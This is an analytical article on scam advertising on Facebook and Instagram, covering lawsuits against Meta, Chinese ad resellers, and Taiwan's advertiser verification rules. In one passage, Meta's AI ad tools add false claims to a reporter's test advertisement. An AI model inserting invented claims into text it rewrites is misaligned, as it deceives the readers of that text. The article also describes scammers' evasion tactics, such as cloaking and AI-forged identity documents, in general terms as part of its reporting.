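Christopher Calise says he lost about $49 to a fake advertisement on Facebook. He and other users have been suing Meta since 2021, according to MediaPost's *Meta Urges Appeals Court To Throw Out Suit Over Scam Ads*. They cite Facebook's terms of service, in which Meta wrote that if it learned of harmful conduct, "we will take appropriate action". They also cite its Community Standards, in which Meta says it removes content that defrauds people.

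In *Calise v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (2024), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, gave the plaintiffs a partial victory. The judges held that if Meta had meant its promise to be binding, it had taken on "a contractual duty separate from its status as a publisher", and Section 230 would not protect it from a claim that it broke that promise. They did not decide whether Meta had meant the promise to be binding.

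Two judges in the same district have since disagreed about whether Meta's terms of service promise to act against fraud. In September 2025 Jeffrey White, in Calise's case, found "unambiguous and well-defined promises" in the terms. In March 2026 Richard Seeborg, in a different case, found that they addressed fraud prevention "only in aspirational terms" and mainly prohibited users from posting scams. White had already conceded that the question was open to dispute, and in January 2026 he let Meta take it to the Ninth Circuit before trial, as Bloomberg Law's *Meta Terms of Service Question in Scam Ad Suit* (2026) reported.

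Meta's lawyers say its terms warn users that Meta may remove their posts and include a disclaimer covering whatever third parties publish. According to MediaPost's *Meta Pushes Court To Toss Scam Ads Suit* (2026), they told the court in September that Meta never promised the "impossible task of preventing a user from ever being exposed to misleading content". Tech Justice Law and its allies reply that the disclaimer covers only what scammers post and leaves Meta responsible for its own promise to act.

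The consumer groups seem to have the stronger argument, because the promise in Meta's terms is narrower than the one its lawyers deny making. Meta said it would act if it learned of harmful conduct, but it is harder to say what counts as learning. Meta's software may rate an advertiser 90 per cent likely to be a scammer, and Meta may then keep running his ads at a higher price. Users can argue that Meta knew enough to act, while Meta can argue that it only suspected a scam or that charging more was an appropriate action. The Ninth Circuit had not announced a decision by early December 2026.

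Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, thinks the courts have gone badly wrong, and warned in *Court Fetishizes Facebook’s TOS Statement That It Takes “Appropriate” Content Moderation Actions* that Section 230 "may never recover" from this line of cases. If published rules become enforceable promises, companies will also have a reason to publish vaguer rules. That would make it harder for honest advertisers to know what is allowed, though it would also stop companies from reassuring users with commitments they don't intend to keep.

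### Advertisements that Meta's AI helped to write

Meta's Advantage+ AI tools rewrite advertisers' text and produce new pictures. Horwitz tried them on test advertisements that asked people whether they wanted to earn 10 per cent a week. The tools suggested ten new versions, one of which offered "a steady weekly income with our proven system", although Horwitz had no system and his text had only asked a question. He rejected the suggestions because some made false claims, and ran the advertisements in his own words. His test shows that the tools can add false claims to an advertisement, but not how often scammers accept them.

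Seeborg's case depended on this point. His *Order Granting Defendant's Motion to Dismiss for Lack of Jurisdiction* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) describes how the investors say they lost more than $300 million. Advertisements on Facebook and Instagram appeared to show well-known financiers, including a senior Bank of America strategist, endorsing an investment community. People who clicked ended up in WhatsApp groups where fake advisers told them to buy shares in China Liberal Education Holdings. The price rose from $5.32 to $7.90 in about a week, while the scammers' partners, who had secretly acquired 240 million shares, were selling. When this became known, the price fell to 15 cents.

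On 24 March 2026 Seeborg refused to dismiss the case under Section 230, because the investors alleged that Meta's AI had generated text and images in the advertisements. The same day, he dismissed a similar suit, *Suddeth v. Meta*, in which the plaintiffs argued only that Meta's algorithms had spread the advertisements to more people. Bloomberg Government reported both rulings. *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (Goldman, 2026) suggests one reading of the first ruling, that new material a model produces may fall outside Section 230, while a platform's choice of who sees a scammer's own words remains protected.

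Meta also argued that it had not known about the fraud, because software, not a person, had reviewed the advertisements. Seeborg called this "confounding", since Meta had chosen to use the software. Goldman agrees that the question of when a machine can be said to know something matters, but thinks Seeborg dealt with it far too quickly. The answer could affect Calise's case as well, because Meta learns almost everything about its advertisers through software.

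The investors' success lasted less than three months. They had got past Section 230 by arguing that Meta helped write the false statements. Meta replied that this made the suit a securities case, and a 1998 federal law bars large class actions that use state law to claim that someone misled investors into buying nationally traded securities. In June Seeborg agreed and dismissed the suit. He left the investors free to sue again, but Goldman doubts that they will, because a federal securities claim is much harder to plead. In July another judge dismissed two similar suits, over nearly $30 million in losses, for the same reason, according to Law360's *Meta Slips Suits Over Pump-And-Dump Scam Ads, For Now*.

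A suit from September 2026 may avoid that obstacle, because the plaintiffs apparently bought no listed shares and the 1998 law may therefore not apply. *Meta sued over crypto fraud* (Kitson, 2026) describes three Americans who say that scammers they met through Meta's advertisements persuaded them to send money or cryptocurrency to digital wallets. They allege that Meta's AI tools helped scammers make hundreds of versions of each advertisement and aim them at vulnerable people. No court has yet tested their claims or found that Meta's AI wrote any particular scam advertisement. Seeborg's ruling in March assumed that the allegations before him were true, as judges do at that stage.

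### Lawsuits over what Meta told the public

Other plaintiffs accuse Meta of misleading people about how hard it fights scams. In April 2026 the Consumer Federation of America, an association of consumer groups, sued in Washington, DC, on behalf of everyone in the city with a Facebook account. Its *Class Action Complaint and Jury Trial Demand* (2026) alleges that Meta knowingly lets scams spread and profits from them while suggesting the opposite in public. The federation asks for damages, Meta's allegedly illegal profits and a court order to change the company's conduct.

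Meta asked the court in June to dismiss the case. It says Section 230 applies because the harm came from other people's advertisements, whatever the plaintiff calls its claim. It also says Facebook users agreed to bring their disputes in California, and that it openly tells them "our enforcement isn't perfect". MediaPost's *Consumer Federation Battles Meta Over Scam Ads* (2026) reported that the Federation disputed the Section 230 argument in July. No ruling had appeared by early December.

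Meta's warning about imperfect enforcement is a fair answer to the complaint that a scam slipped through. It is a weaker answer to the Federation's charge that Meta recognised probable scammers and kept them because they paid, since a reader of the warning would expect mistakes but not a deliberate choice of that kind.

Governments have brought similar cases. The US Virgin Islands sued in December 2025, and Stone said that Meta strongly disagreed with the allegations. The County of Santa Clara followed in May 2026, claiming that Meta's AI tools help to create scam advertisements. It wants civil penalties, repayment and an injunction, according to *People of the State of California v. Meta*, a summary of the case by the law firm BLB&G. On 22 October Rhode Island became the first state to sue. Its Attorney General's Office, in *Attorney General Neronha sues Meta for fraudulent advertisements*,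 accuses Meta of helping to "create, refine, and distribute" fraudulent advertisements and of using its data on users to aim them at vulnerable people, especially the elderly. All of this is still only alleged, and much of it rests on the documents that Reuters published.

Unlike Calise, these governments can ask for penalties that don't depend on one person's $49 loss, and they probably aren't bound by the users' agreement to sue in California. Section 230 also may not protect Meta from a trial. In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit dismissed Meta's early appeal on Section 230 in a case about harm to children and refused to delay the trial, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Celebrates Yet Another Court Order* (2026).

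A recent privacy case suggests how much a court can make a company pay for misleading the public. Law360's *Meta Owes $25B After NM Data Privacy Trial* reported that a New Mexico judge ordered Meta in October 2026 to pay $25 billion for lying about how it handled people's data. The case did not concern scam advertisements, and a higher court could still reduce the sum. But it is 25 times what Meta's staff expected the company to pay in fines for scams, and more than three years of income from the riskiest scam advertisements.

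## Chinese advertising resellers and the return of banned advertisers

Bigger penalties would give Meta a stronger reason to ban scammers, but a ban achieves little if the scammer can come back the next day. In China, Meta often doesn't know who its advertisers are, because it sells most of its advertising there through other companies. In December 2025 Horwitz and his Reuters colleague Engen Tham described the results, again drawing on internal documents.

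China blocks Facebook and Instagram but lets its businesses advertise on them to people in other countries. Meta's revenue from these businesses grew from $7.4 billion in 2022 to $18.4 billion in 2024. Meta calculated that about 19 per cent of the 2024 revenue, or roughly $3.5 billion, came from advertisements for scams, illegal gambling, pornography and other banned content. Meta staff called China the company's top "Scam Exporting Nation" and noticed that scams declined worldwide during the Golden Week holiday in October, when hundreds of millions of Chinese people travel.

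The 19 per cent is an average that includes Shein and Temu, online retailers that Meta's staff did not blame for the fraud. They were Meta's biggest advertisers worldwide in July 2024, together spending $17 million a day. If they kept up that rate all year, they spent $6.2 billion, and banned advertisements made up about 29 per cent of what the other Chinese advertisers spent.

### Eleven resellers and the advertisers behind them

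Chinese businesses can't easily reach Meta's platforms to open their own accounts. Meta therefore pays 11 large Chinese agencies, its top-tier resellers, a commission of about 10 per cent to recruit advertisers and run their advertisements from "agency accounts". The resellers share these accounts with smaller, second-tier agencies, which bring in a constantly changing set of advertisers.

When one of these advertisements breaks the rules, Meta sees an account that belongs to a reseller it trusts. The reseller may know only which agency was using the account, and the agency may know the advertiser only as a name in a chat. Everyone in the chain earns money from the advertisement, and fraud costs them nothing unless Meta imposes a penalty.

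In 2024 Meta hired Propellerfish, a London consultancy, to find out why its Chinese business produced so many banned advertisements. One of the consultants posed as a customer and spoke to a specialist in getting advertisements past Meta's checks, who said that whether the advertisements broke the rules "doesn't make much difference for us". Propellerfish concluded that Meta's own behaviour and policies were encouraging systemic corruption in the market. Other platforms also sell through agencies in China, but Propellerfish found TikTok stricter and said Google required thorough identity checks. It also found that the Chinese authorities don't interfere when the victims live abroad, so losing an account may be the only punishment for a scammer in China who targets people in other countries.

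### Advertisements that ran while they waited for review

Meta's software often removes ordinary advertisers' advertisements as soon as it flags them. But flagged advertisements from the top-tier resellers' accounts stayed up until staff had reviewed them, a protection Meta called "whitelisting" or "mistake prevention". According to one internal document, the delay gave scammers enough time to "accomplish their objectives by gaining massive impressions". On its website, one official partner promised customers an "80% lower chance of suspension".

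A second review by a person is a sensible way to protect honest exporters from a faulty filter. But Meta attached this protection to the account, and the reseller could let strangers use the account. An advertiser with no record could therefore rent an account and benefit from someone else's good record.

Horwitz tested how easy this was. He chose three second-tier agencies, two of which appeared in Meta's public directory of approved partners. All three asked whether he intended to follow Meta's advertising rules. When he said he didn't and showed them his text, none refused, though they charged him a slightly higher commission. He paid $30 or less to set up each account, in advance and in cryptocurrency, plus a share of whatever he spent on advertising. The accounts carried the names of the companies that had supplied them, including two leading Meta partners, GatherOne and a unit of Cheetah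 Mobile.

For a week in November 2025, Horwitz ran the advertisements that Meta's AI tools had offered to rewrite. They showed money raining down on a man at his computer and mentioned returns of 10 per cent a week, which would turn $1,000 into about $142,000 in a year. Meta began approving them within 20 minutes. They reached more than 20,000 people in the United States, Europe, India and Brazil, and within four days they had drawn more than three dozen enquiries, including one from a man in North Carolina who had been up all night looking for work. Horwitz told those who wrote to him that he was a reporter.

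This was a small test, and Horwitz's advertisements were milder than a real scammer's, since lawyers had cleared the wording and he made no false claim. But he also hid less than a scammer would, because he used his own name. As a rough comparison, he tried an account without an agency's protection, and Meta's systems immediately shut down his flagged advertisements. Meta responded to his questions by deleting the partner directory and reviewing the programme. Stone said that company policy forbids Chinese partners to work with agencies or advertisers outside China. Two of Horwitz's agencies were outside China.

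### The crackdown of 2024 and its reversal

In 2024 Meta introduced a strict measure, withdrew it, and tracked banned advertising before, during and after, providing a natural experiment.

In April 2024, staff warned the leaders of Meta's safety operations that the company needed to invest significantly "to reduce growing harm". Meta set up a team with stronger enforcement tools to fight fraud from China. During the second half of the year, the share of its Chinese revenue that came from banned advertisements fell from 19 to 9 per cent.

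Within a few months, the team had cut banned advertising's share of Meta's revenue from China to 9 per cent, about the same as in the rest of the world. If banned advertising made up 10.1 per cent of Meta's worldwide revenue in 2024, as the company had projected, and 19 per cent of its revenue from China, then it made up about 9 per cent of revenue elsewhere.

Late that year, according to an internal document, Meta asked the team to pause its work after an "Integrity Strategy pivot and follow-up from Zuck". It then disbanded the team. It also shelved other measures that had worked in internal tests and lifted a freeze, in force since 2023, on new Chinese agencies. By the middle of 2025, banned advertisements were back at about 16 per cent of Meta's revenue from China.

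The share fell when the team started and rose after it stopped, a pattern much harder to explain by luck or a quiet half-year for scammers than a fall alone would be. A general increase in scams, which Meta says are spiking across the internet, may explain part of the rise. If losing the team affected the measurement, Meta probably found fewer of the violations, so the true share may have been higher than 16 per cent.

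Meta changed several things at once, though, which makes it harder to say what caused the rebound. The new agencies are an obvious possible cause. *Former Meta integrity chief says new report reveals 'disappointing' ad fraud epidemic* (Lazarus, 2025) reports that Meta had let in 4,000 second-tier agencies, and that half of the $240 million a year in advertising they brought broke Meta's safety rules. That half is $120 million, but the rebound of seven percentage points on $18.4 billion is about $1.3 billion. Unless the new agencies grew very quickly, at least nine-tenths of the rebound came from elsewhere, most likely from existing agencies and advertisers. Stone also said that Meta froze new agencies again in late 2024 because so many of them misbehaved.

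Horwitz and Tham could not find out exactly what Mark Zuckerberg had asked for. Stone said that Meta had always meant the team to be temporary, that Zuckerberg did not order its closure, and that he had told staff to redouble their efforts against scams everywhere, including in China. Lazarus reported that Stone also said the teams had doubled their target for reducing fraud.

Stone cites a worldwide fall in user reports, which could happen even while the Chinese share rose, so it doesn't contradict the documents. In February 2025 managers stopped trying to bring Chinese advertisements to "parity" with those from elsewhere, and decided only to "maintain the % of global harm" that came from China. Stone said this let the company concentrate on the most serious harms worldwide. That would be a good reason if Meta's staff could prevent more harm elsewhere, but by Meta's own estimate China produced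 about a quarter of all its advertisements for scams and banned products, and its China team had just halved the problem.

The other possible explanation is lost revenue. At 2024 levels, a cut of ten percentage points meant about $920 million less from banned advertisements every six months, before counting revenue from other advertisers who took up the space. That is nearly seven times the $135 million that Meta was prepared to lose to enforcement in the first half of 2025. Nobody outside the company knows whether the team was disbanded because of its success, but it could hardly have repeated that success under a limit that counted gross losses.

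Revenue certainly affected a later decision. In May 2025 staff examined 800 Chinese advertising accounts that had run $28 million of rule-breaking advertisements in a month. More than three-quarters of that spending came from accounts with partner protection. When someone asked whether Meta would punish the resellers responsible, a colleague answered no, because "the revenue impact is too high". The enforcement team instead proposed closing accounts responsible for $2.8 million a month, and first wanted to check that the staff in charge of advertising growth did not object. Stone said these figures weren't final and that Meta removed many dozens of accounts.

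The staff who made the proposal noted that the advertisers could move to accounts Meta had left open, so it was "likely the revenue will return".

### How a banned advertiser hides

Advertisers can disguise who they are, whose account they use, or what they are selling. Opening a Facebook account takes little more than a name and a date of birth, and Propellerfish found fake and stolen accounts throughout the Chinese market. Some advertisers used AI tools to produce false documents in case Meta asked for proof of identity.

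Advertisers usually disguise the product by cloaking, which means showing Meta's review system a harmless web page and real users a different one. In February 2026, Meta sued a Vietnamese advertiser who Meta says got past its review this way. His advertisements offered deep discounts on brands such as Longchamp to people who completed a survey. Buyers paid by card for goods that never arrived, then found recurring charges they had not agreed to.

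A company that checks its customers' papers can still miss obvious problems. Beijing Tengze, the advertiser that Meta charged more instead of banning, was among Meta's biggest customers, alongside American Express, BMW and Chanel. Reuters looked for its registered headquarters on a residential street in a mountain town nearly two hours from Beijing and found that the address did not exist. Chinese records showed that the company had closed in early 2025. Its majority owner controlled other companies that say they advertise on Facebook and Instagram. One of these left its Shenzhen office in 2024 after missing rent payments and was recruiting again a few months later, with a preference for people who had sold black-market goods in Europe and America. Reuters did not report that this second company ran scams on Meta, but a ban on Beijing Tengze alone would not have affected it.

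Researchers have measured the same kind of evasion outside Meta. In *Exploring the Dynamics of Search Advertiser Fraud* (2017), DeBlasio, Guha and colleagues analysed more than two years of internal records from Microsoft's Bing search engine. Over that period, the fraudulent share of new advertising accounts opened each day rose from more than a third to more than half. Bing made 35 per cent of its closures before the account had shown an advertisement, and most of the rest within eight hours of the account's first one.

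Microsoft had a financial reason to act quickly against fraud on Bing that Meta may lack. Fraudsters on Bing often paid with stolen cards, so Microsoft could not collect the money and lost more than $10 million a month. Chinese resellers buy advertising from Meta themselves, and Horwitz had to pay his agencies in advance, so Meta probably gets paid whoever the advertiser is.

Accounts are also cheap. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* describes an index of what sellers charge to pass the text-message check that platforms use on new users. For Meta, the worldwide average in the year to July 2025 was about eight cents. Across all platforms, the average was 26 cents in the United States but $4.93 in Japan, where SIM cards cost more and buyers must show photo identification. When the researchers tried to verify fake American accounts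 on Facebook, one large seller's service succeeded 21 per cent of the time and another's more than 90 per cent. Even a buyer who paid for failed attempts would spend little more than a dollar per verified account. Horwitz presumably paid the $30 for the reseller's protection, since an account alone costs so much less.

### What a $30 account does to a ban

Suppose a scammer makes a profit *V* from an account before Meta detects him, and a replacement account costs him *K*. He will stop after a ban only if

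$$V < K$$

Horwitz planned to spend about $300 on advertising and drew some 36 enquiries. If a scammer did the same and persuaded just one of those people to send him $1,000, he would make $700. A new account for $30 would take about 4 per cent of that, so he would buy one. Even if only every second campaign found a victim, he would make $200 per campaign on average, before paying for the account, and would still come back.

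Faster detection helps only a little. If the $700 came in evenly over four days, he would have earned back the $30 in about four hours. Bing took up to eight hours to close most of the fraudulent accounts that managed to advertise, so matching its speed would not have deterred him. Faster detection helps even less against investment scams, because the advertisement only collects contacts. The scammer moves them to WhatsApp and takes their money over the following weeks, when it no longer matters to him whether Meta has closed the account.

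Stopping him before his first advertisement works better. If Meta catches a share *b* of his accounts that early, he has to buy several to get one that works, and each working account costs him

$$\frac{K}{1-b}$$

| Share of accounts caught before the first advertisement | Cost of one working account | What he keeps of his $700 |
|---|---|---|
| None | $30 | $670 |
| 35 per cent, as at Bing | $46 | $654 |
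| 90 per cent | $300 | $400 |
| 99 per cent | $3,000 | a loss of $2,300 |

He breaks even when Meta catches about 96 per cent. Platforms probably can't reach that rate without turning away many honest newcomers, so raising *K* is more promising.

The sample of 800 Chinese accounts suggests that $700 is a modest assumption, because each account ran an average of $35,000 worth of rule-breaking advertisements in a month. An advertiser who kept only a tenth of that as profit would earn back the $30 price of a replacement account in about six hours. The C$40,000 (about US$28,000) that Mike Lavery lost through his friend's hijacked Facebook account would have paid for more than 900 replacement accounts.

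The condition above determines whether a scammer gives up, but a platform can reduce the harm even if he never does, which is how the crackdown could work. If Meta takes nine days to find him and he needs one day to set up again, he is advertising 90 per cent of the time. If Meta finds him in one day, he is advertising half the time. Bing's records fit this pattern. Over the two years, the share of sign-ups that were fraudulent grew, while the activity of fraudulent accounts fell by nearly half. The improvement lasts only as long as someone keeps closing accounts, and Meta disbanded the team that was doing it.

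### Why resellers have more to lose

The threat of losing access to Meta would matter much more to a reseller than to a scammer, because a reseller can't replace its partnership for $30. If all of Meta's Chinese revenue in 2024 had passed equally through the 11 top resellers, each would have sold about $1.7 billion of advertising and earned about $167 million in commission, including $32 million from banned advertisements. A reseller that expected to lose the partnership over those advertisements would earn more by giving up the $32 million and keeping the other $135 million.

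Rob Leathern, the former Facebook executive, suggested this approach to Lazarus. If Meta measures how often each partner's advertisements break the rules, he said, "you can just fire your worst-performing customers". Meta would not necessarily lose those partners' honest advertisers, since ten other resellers would be glad to have them.

Meta chose a milder penalty, paying lower commissions from early 2025 to agencies that brought in too many scams. Horwitz and Tham found little sign that this changed the agencies' behaviour, perhaps because agencies can pass the lost commission on to scammers. The agencies in Horwitz's test charged him extra once they knew he would break the rules. Scammers who can afford the extra charge still advertise, as they do under Meta's penalty bids.

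In February 2026, after the Reuters investigation, Meta sent cease-and-desist letters to eight former partners that had offered to restore banned accounts or rented out trusted ones, and it said it was improving how it vets partners. It also said it had suspended the payment methods of the scammers it was suing, closed related accounts, blocked their web domains and told other companies about them. These steps raise *K*, because a scammer who returns must replace his website and means of payment as well as his account.

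GatherOne, whose account Horwitz had used, remained a Meta partner and received four awards in January 2026 at Meta's summit for agencies in Hong Kong. The Tech Transparency Project's *Meta's Chinese Partner Behind Deluge of Nudify Ads* reported in July that 210 Facebook pages naming GatherOne as advertiser and payer had run 30,800 advertisements in the European Union for face-swapping and other AI apps. At least 7,600 of these promoted apps that can make fake nude or sexual images of real women, which Meta bans. Meta had removed advertisements from 179 of the pages, but at least two dozen kept advertising afterwards.

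The disclosures show who placed and paid for the advertisements, but not whether GatherOne knew what was in each one. After publication, GatherOne said it had stopped accepting new account applications for such services. Meta said it takes "aggressive steps" against these apps, and that advertisers who break its rules risk financial penalties and losing their accounts. In September, the Tech Transparency Project's *Meta Ran Hundreds of Paid Ads with Child Sexual Abuse Imagery* (2026) reported that Meta's Chinese partners, including a state-controlled company, had placed several of the illegal advertisements it found.

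Resellers explain only part of the problem. Indicator's *Meta ran at least 11,000 ads for AI nudifiers this year*, also from September, counted 11,336 advertisements for websites that make fake sexual images, and only about 40 of them appeared to come through GatherOne. Meta eventually removed 85.7 per cent, but at least 5,909, more than half of the total, promoted web domains or came from publishers that Indicator had already reported to Meta. Advertisers who return with a reported domain have changed little, though Meta described the findings as another case of criminals adapting their tactics to get round its moderation. Meta could have caught many of these advertisements by checking their links against the reported domains, whichever account had paid for them.

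## Compulsory advertiser verification in Taiwan

A banned advertiser can return to Meta under a new name partly because Meta rarely checks who its advertisers are. Advertiser verification means checking an advertiser's identity before its advertisements may run. Taiwan, which has 23 million people, forced Meta to verify every advertiser, and Horwitz obtained Meta's internal studies of the results.

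### From financial advertisers to all advertisers

Scammers in Taiwan often used famous people's names. In October 2023 the Taipei Times (2023) described fake advertisements that used the names of Sophie Chang, whose husband founded the chip maker TSMC, and Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia. That year Taiwan passed a law requiring platforms to verify anyone who advertised financial products. Regulators also told Meta to respond to fraud reports within 24 hours. Meta was given more time at its request, but it still did not satisfy the government in the following months.

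A rule that covers only financial advertisers is easy to avoid, because the platform has to recognise an advertisement as financial before it asks for identification. A scammer can offer a free book by a famous investor, with a link to a chat group, and mention shares only once people have joined. A platform that verifies every advertiser doesn't have to sort the advertisements first.

In 2024 Taiwan extended the duty to all advertisers on the largest platforms. The Fraud Crime Hazard Prevention Act came into force that July, and the Ministry of Digital Affairs (2024) applied it to Google, YouTube, Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and the messaging service LINE. Verification became compulsory on 1 January 2025.

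According to *Online Advertising Platforms' Anti-Fraud Liability in Taiwan*, a guide by the law firm Winkler Partners, a platform must verify both the advertiser and whoever pays for the advertisement, and must normally show users who they are. If the police or the ministry report a suspected scam, the platform must remove or block it within 24 hours and must also temporarily suspend the advertiser's account. Ordinary fines run from about $7,000 to $345,000. For serious violations, the government can restrict access to the platform.

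The Act also changes both costs a platform weighs when it sets a ban threshold. A platform that fails to act on a report can owe the victims compensation jointly with the scammer, so missing a scammer costs it more. It owes nothing to an honest advertiser it suspends while complying with the Act, so a wrongful suspension costs it less. The honest advertiser still loses sales, but the platform has less reason to prevent this.

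Regulators told Meta that they would fine it $180,000 for every unverified scam advertisement it ran. Meta's staff calculated that the fines would exceed its total profits in Taiwan and that leaving the market would be cheaper than disobeying. Meta rushed to verify its advertisers before the deadline. Its other figures imply that it sold about $1.9 billion of advertising a year in Taiwan, so fines for 10,600 advertisements would have equalled a year's revenue there. In the first half of 2026, Meta removed about 16,000 scam advertisements a day in Taiwan (蘇, 2026, *Meta最新數據公開！2026年主動下架 310萬詐騙廣告*).

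Unlike the $1 billion in fines that Meta expected worldwide, this penalty would have grown with every unverified scam advertisement, and each would have cost Meta far more than it brought in.

Meta has paid very little so far. Taiwan fined it about $590,000 for four violations in 2025, roughly what Meta earns from advertising there every three hours. In August 2026 the government imposed two more fines of NT$5 million each (about $170,000), according to SETN's *涉違詐防條例挨罰千萬 Meta：逾99%時限內處置完成*. One concerned the labelling of AI-generated images of people and the other Meta's handling of scam advertisements; neither was for failing to verify an advertiser. Meta replied that it had dealt with more than 99 per cent of reported links within 24 hours.

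Legislators from the opposition Kuomintang party think the ministry is too lenient. SETN's *詐騙2年狂撈1643億！藍營批Meta賺黑心錢 曝數發部每案「平均罰3.1萬」* reported their claim that fines averaged NT$31,000 a case. That is well below the legal minimum of NT$200,000, so they probably counted cases that brought no fine. The total fines could be small because the law deters violations or because the ministry rarely looks for them.

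### A fall of 29 per cent or of 96 per cent

Before the new rules, Meta calculated that 18 per cent of its advertising in Taiwan, worth $342 million a year, broke at least one of its rules against false advertising or banned products. In Meta's tests, compulsory verification immediately cut scam advertisements by as much as 29 per cent in the few places that required it, including Taiwan and Singapore. Taiwan's digital ministry told Reuters that a year of stricter regulation had cut investment scam advertisements by 96 per cent and impersonation advertisements by 94 per cent.

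Both could be right, because the ministry's figures cover two types of scam, while Meta's covers scam advertisements in general. Suppose that 30 of every 100 scam advertisements were of the ministry's two types, and that 95 per cent of those disappeared while the other 70 kept running. The total would fall by 28.5 per cent, almost exactly what Meta found. Some scammers may also have switched from fake investments to fake shops, which would improve the ministry's figures more than it helped the public.

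Meta also tested verification alone, soon after it began. During the longer period covered by the ministry's figures, Taiwan built an AI system to scan advertisements on Meta's platform, opened a website where citizens could report scams, and set up partnerships with private groups to detect them. These measures may have reduced scam advertisements more than the identity check did. The ministry also counts only the scams that its scanner or the public finds, so a scammer who learns what the scanner looks for can disappear from the figures while continuing to run scams.

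Meta can see every advertisement, but it defines scams narrowly, as the Singapore police discovered. It also had a reason to want a low figure, since it was resisting verification elsewhere. However, these were internal tests, and the same staff wrote that verification would reduce scams. The 29 per cent is probably the better guide to what an identity check achieves by itself, though it was the highest result and not the average.

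Police data suggest that victims benefited too. 蘇 found 43 per cent fewer reported cases of telephone and online fraud in July 2026 than in August 2024, before verification began, and 71 per cent lower losses. These figures compare two single months and include scams that never involved an advertisement. They support the view that Taiwan's campaign as a whole worked, but they can't show how much of the improvement came from checking advertisers.

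Fraudsters were still submitting advertisements in large numbers a year and a half after verification became compulsory. The Ministry of Digital Affairs reported in September 2026 that Meta had removed 10.9 million scam advertisements in Taiwan since March 2024. About 3.1 million of those were removed in 2026, or roughly 480,000 a month, up from 355,000 a month before 2026. Better detection may explain the increase.

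### Where the blocked advertisements went

Many scammers give Meta a budget and a list of countries, and its software decides how much to spend in each. Suppose a scammer has $900 a day for Taiwan, the United States and Brazil, and the software spends $300 in each. If Taiwan's rule blocks him there, the software can spend $450 in each of the other two. Meta still earns $900, and Americans and Brazilians see more of his advertisements.

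This movement of abuse from one place to another is called displacement, and Meta's staff observed it. In March 2025 they wrote that the revenue from advertisements blocked in Taiwan was "redistributed/rerouted to the remaining target countries", and added, "This would go for harm as well."

If verification removes a share *c* of a country's scam advertisements, and a share *m* of those reappears elsewhere, the worldwide reduction, measured against that country's original total, is

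$$c\,(1-m)$$

With Meta's figure of 29 per cent and an *m* of 80 per cent, Taiwan has 29 fewer scam advertisements for every 100 that used to run there, but the world has only about 6 fewer. The 80 per cent is invented, though Meta's staff found that the company recovered much of the revenue it lost.

Harm probably moves to other countries less completely than revenue does. A Chinese-language advertisement with a Taiwanese television host's face will fool few people in Brazil, even if Meta charges the scammer for showing it there. But a fake handbag shop works almost anywhere.

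Meta could limit displacement without any new law. An advertiser who chooses to advertise in Taiwan and then won't verify his identity gives the company some reason for suspicion. That isn't enough for a ban, because he may be an honest shopkeeper who doesn't think a small market is worth the paperwork. But Meta could hold his advertisements in every country until he verifies himself. Instead, its software showed them to people in countries that didn't require verification.

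Staff concluded that unless Meta enforced verification everywhere, it would be moving scams to other countries more than fighting them. In briefing notes prepared for Mark Zuckerberg, they warned that those countries would probably crack down too. Stone couldn't say whether Zuckerberg had received the notes.

### Why Meta refused to check everyone

Google announced in 2020 that it would gradually verify all its advertisers, and said in 2025 that it had verified more than 90 per cent of them. Meta's staff noticed that this was "recalibrating industry and regulatory expectations". Since 2018, Meta had required political advertisers in the United States to provide an identity document and a confirmed American address, after Russian advertisers had posed as Americans in the 2016 election. Rob Leathern, who ran that programme, expected Meta to extend it.

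In November 2024 Meta's staff proposed announcing a goal of verifying all advertisers. They argued that this would let the company set its own timetable, choose its own definition of verification and negotiate better with lawmakers. They planned the announcement for the first half of 2025 but postponed it, and then the leadership changed its mind. Meta settled on a "reactive only" policy, under which it would verify all advertisers only where the law required it.

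Meta could have introduced the check in any country in less than six weeks, but the cost deterred it. Staff estimated that verifying all advertisers would cost about $2 billion, and that blocking unverified ones could eventually cost up to 4.8 per cent of revenue, or $7.9 billion a year on 2024 revenue of $164.5 billion. The lost sales therefore mattered much more than the cost of the checks. A company that verifies advertisers for Google had quoted at least $20 per advertiser, but Stone said that Meta turned it down because its process took too long, regardless of price. Managers also worried about Meta's paid verification badges, for which some businesses pay up to $349.99 a month.

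Two other figures make the 4.8 per cent look less alarming. Verified advertisers supplied 55 per cent of Meta's advertising revenue in 2024, and even in the worst case Meta expected to keep about nine-tenths of the remaining 45 per cent. Meta had also planned to cut the share of its revenue from scams and banned goods by 4.3 percentage points by 2027. Verification might therefore have cost little more than Meta had already decided to give up, although some of the lost revenue would have come from honest businesses.

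The benefit to victims could also be large. If a fifth of the $50 billion that Americans lose in scams linked to Meta's platforms comes through advertisements, a 29 per cent cut would save them about $2.9 billion a year. That saving, in one country alone, is more than the whole estimated cost of the checks. But Meta would pay for the checks without receiving the savings.

Meta also prepared to delay governments that wanted to compel it to verify advertisers. Its staff wrote a "playbook" that advised offering voluntary verification a year before an expected law and asking the regulator to wait for results. Six months later, Meta would require checks only of "new and risky" advertisers. If the government insisted on checks for all advertisers, staff were to ask for an extension. Stone denied that Meta had tried to stall or weaken regulation.

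Financial regulators in Hong Kong considered rules that would have forced platforms to verify financial advertisers, but instead accepted a voluntary "anti-scam charter" that Meta had helped them draft. In July 2025 a Meta lobbyist reported this as a success, writing that the final text did not "introduce new commitments or require additional product development". The regulators said they lacked the power to impose verification themselves.

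### Forged documents, rented accounts and local fronts

Stone argued publicly that verification is "not a silver bullet" and works best alongside "other, higher-impact tools". Good evidence supports the first claim. An analysis by Meta in Taiwan found that unverified advertisers produced twice as much problematic advertising as those who had submitted their details. If that refers to total volume, a third of the problematic advertising came from advertisers who had submitted their details, and it would have continued even if Meta had blocked everyone else. The 63 scam advertisers whom Meta had authorised to run political advertisements had also passed an identity check.

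Advertisers can pass verification with forged documents, which some Chinese advertisers make with AI, and a check that accepts a photograph of a passport is easy to pass this way. Taiwan's rules allow stronger methods, such as digital signatures or matching the advertiser to a bank account, which a forged picture can't satisfy. They also allow one-time passwords, but a password sent by text message shows only that someone controls a phone number, and scammers can pay a few cents to get past such a check. The protection therefore depends on which method the platform chooses for which advertiser, and the law leaves platforms to assess the risk.

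Rented accounts were less of a problem in Taiwan than elsewhere. Horwitz ran test advertisements from accounts rented through a Chinese reseller, but Meta's system wouldn't let him select Taiwan or Singapore. The reseller's reputation was not enough to advertise there. A determined scammer would have found someone with a verified identity to advertise for him, which Horwitz did not do.

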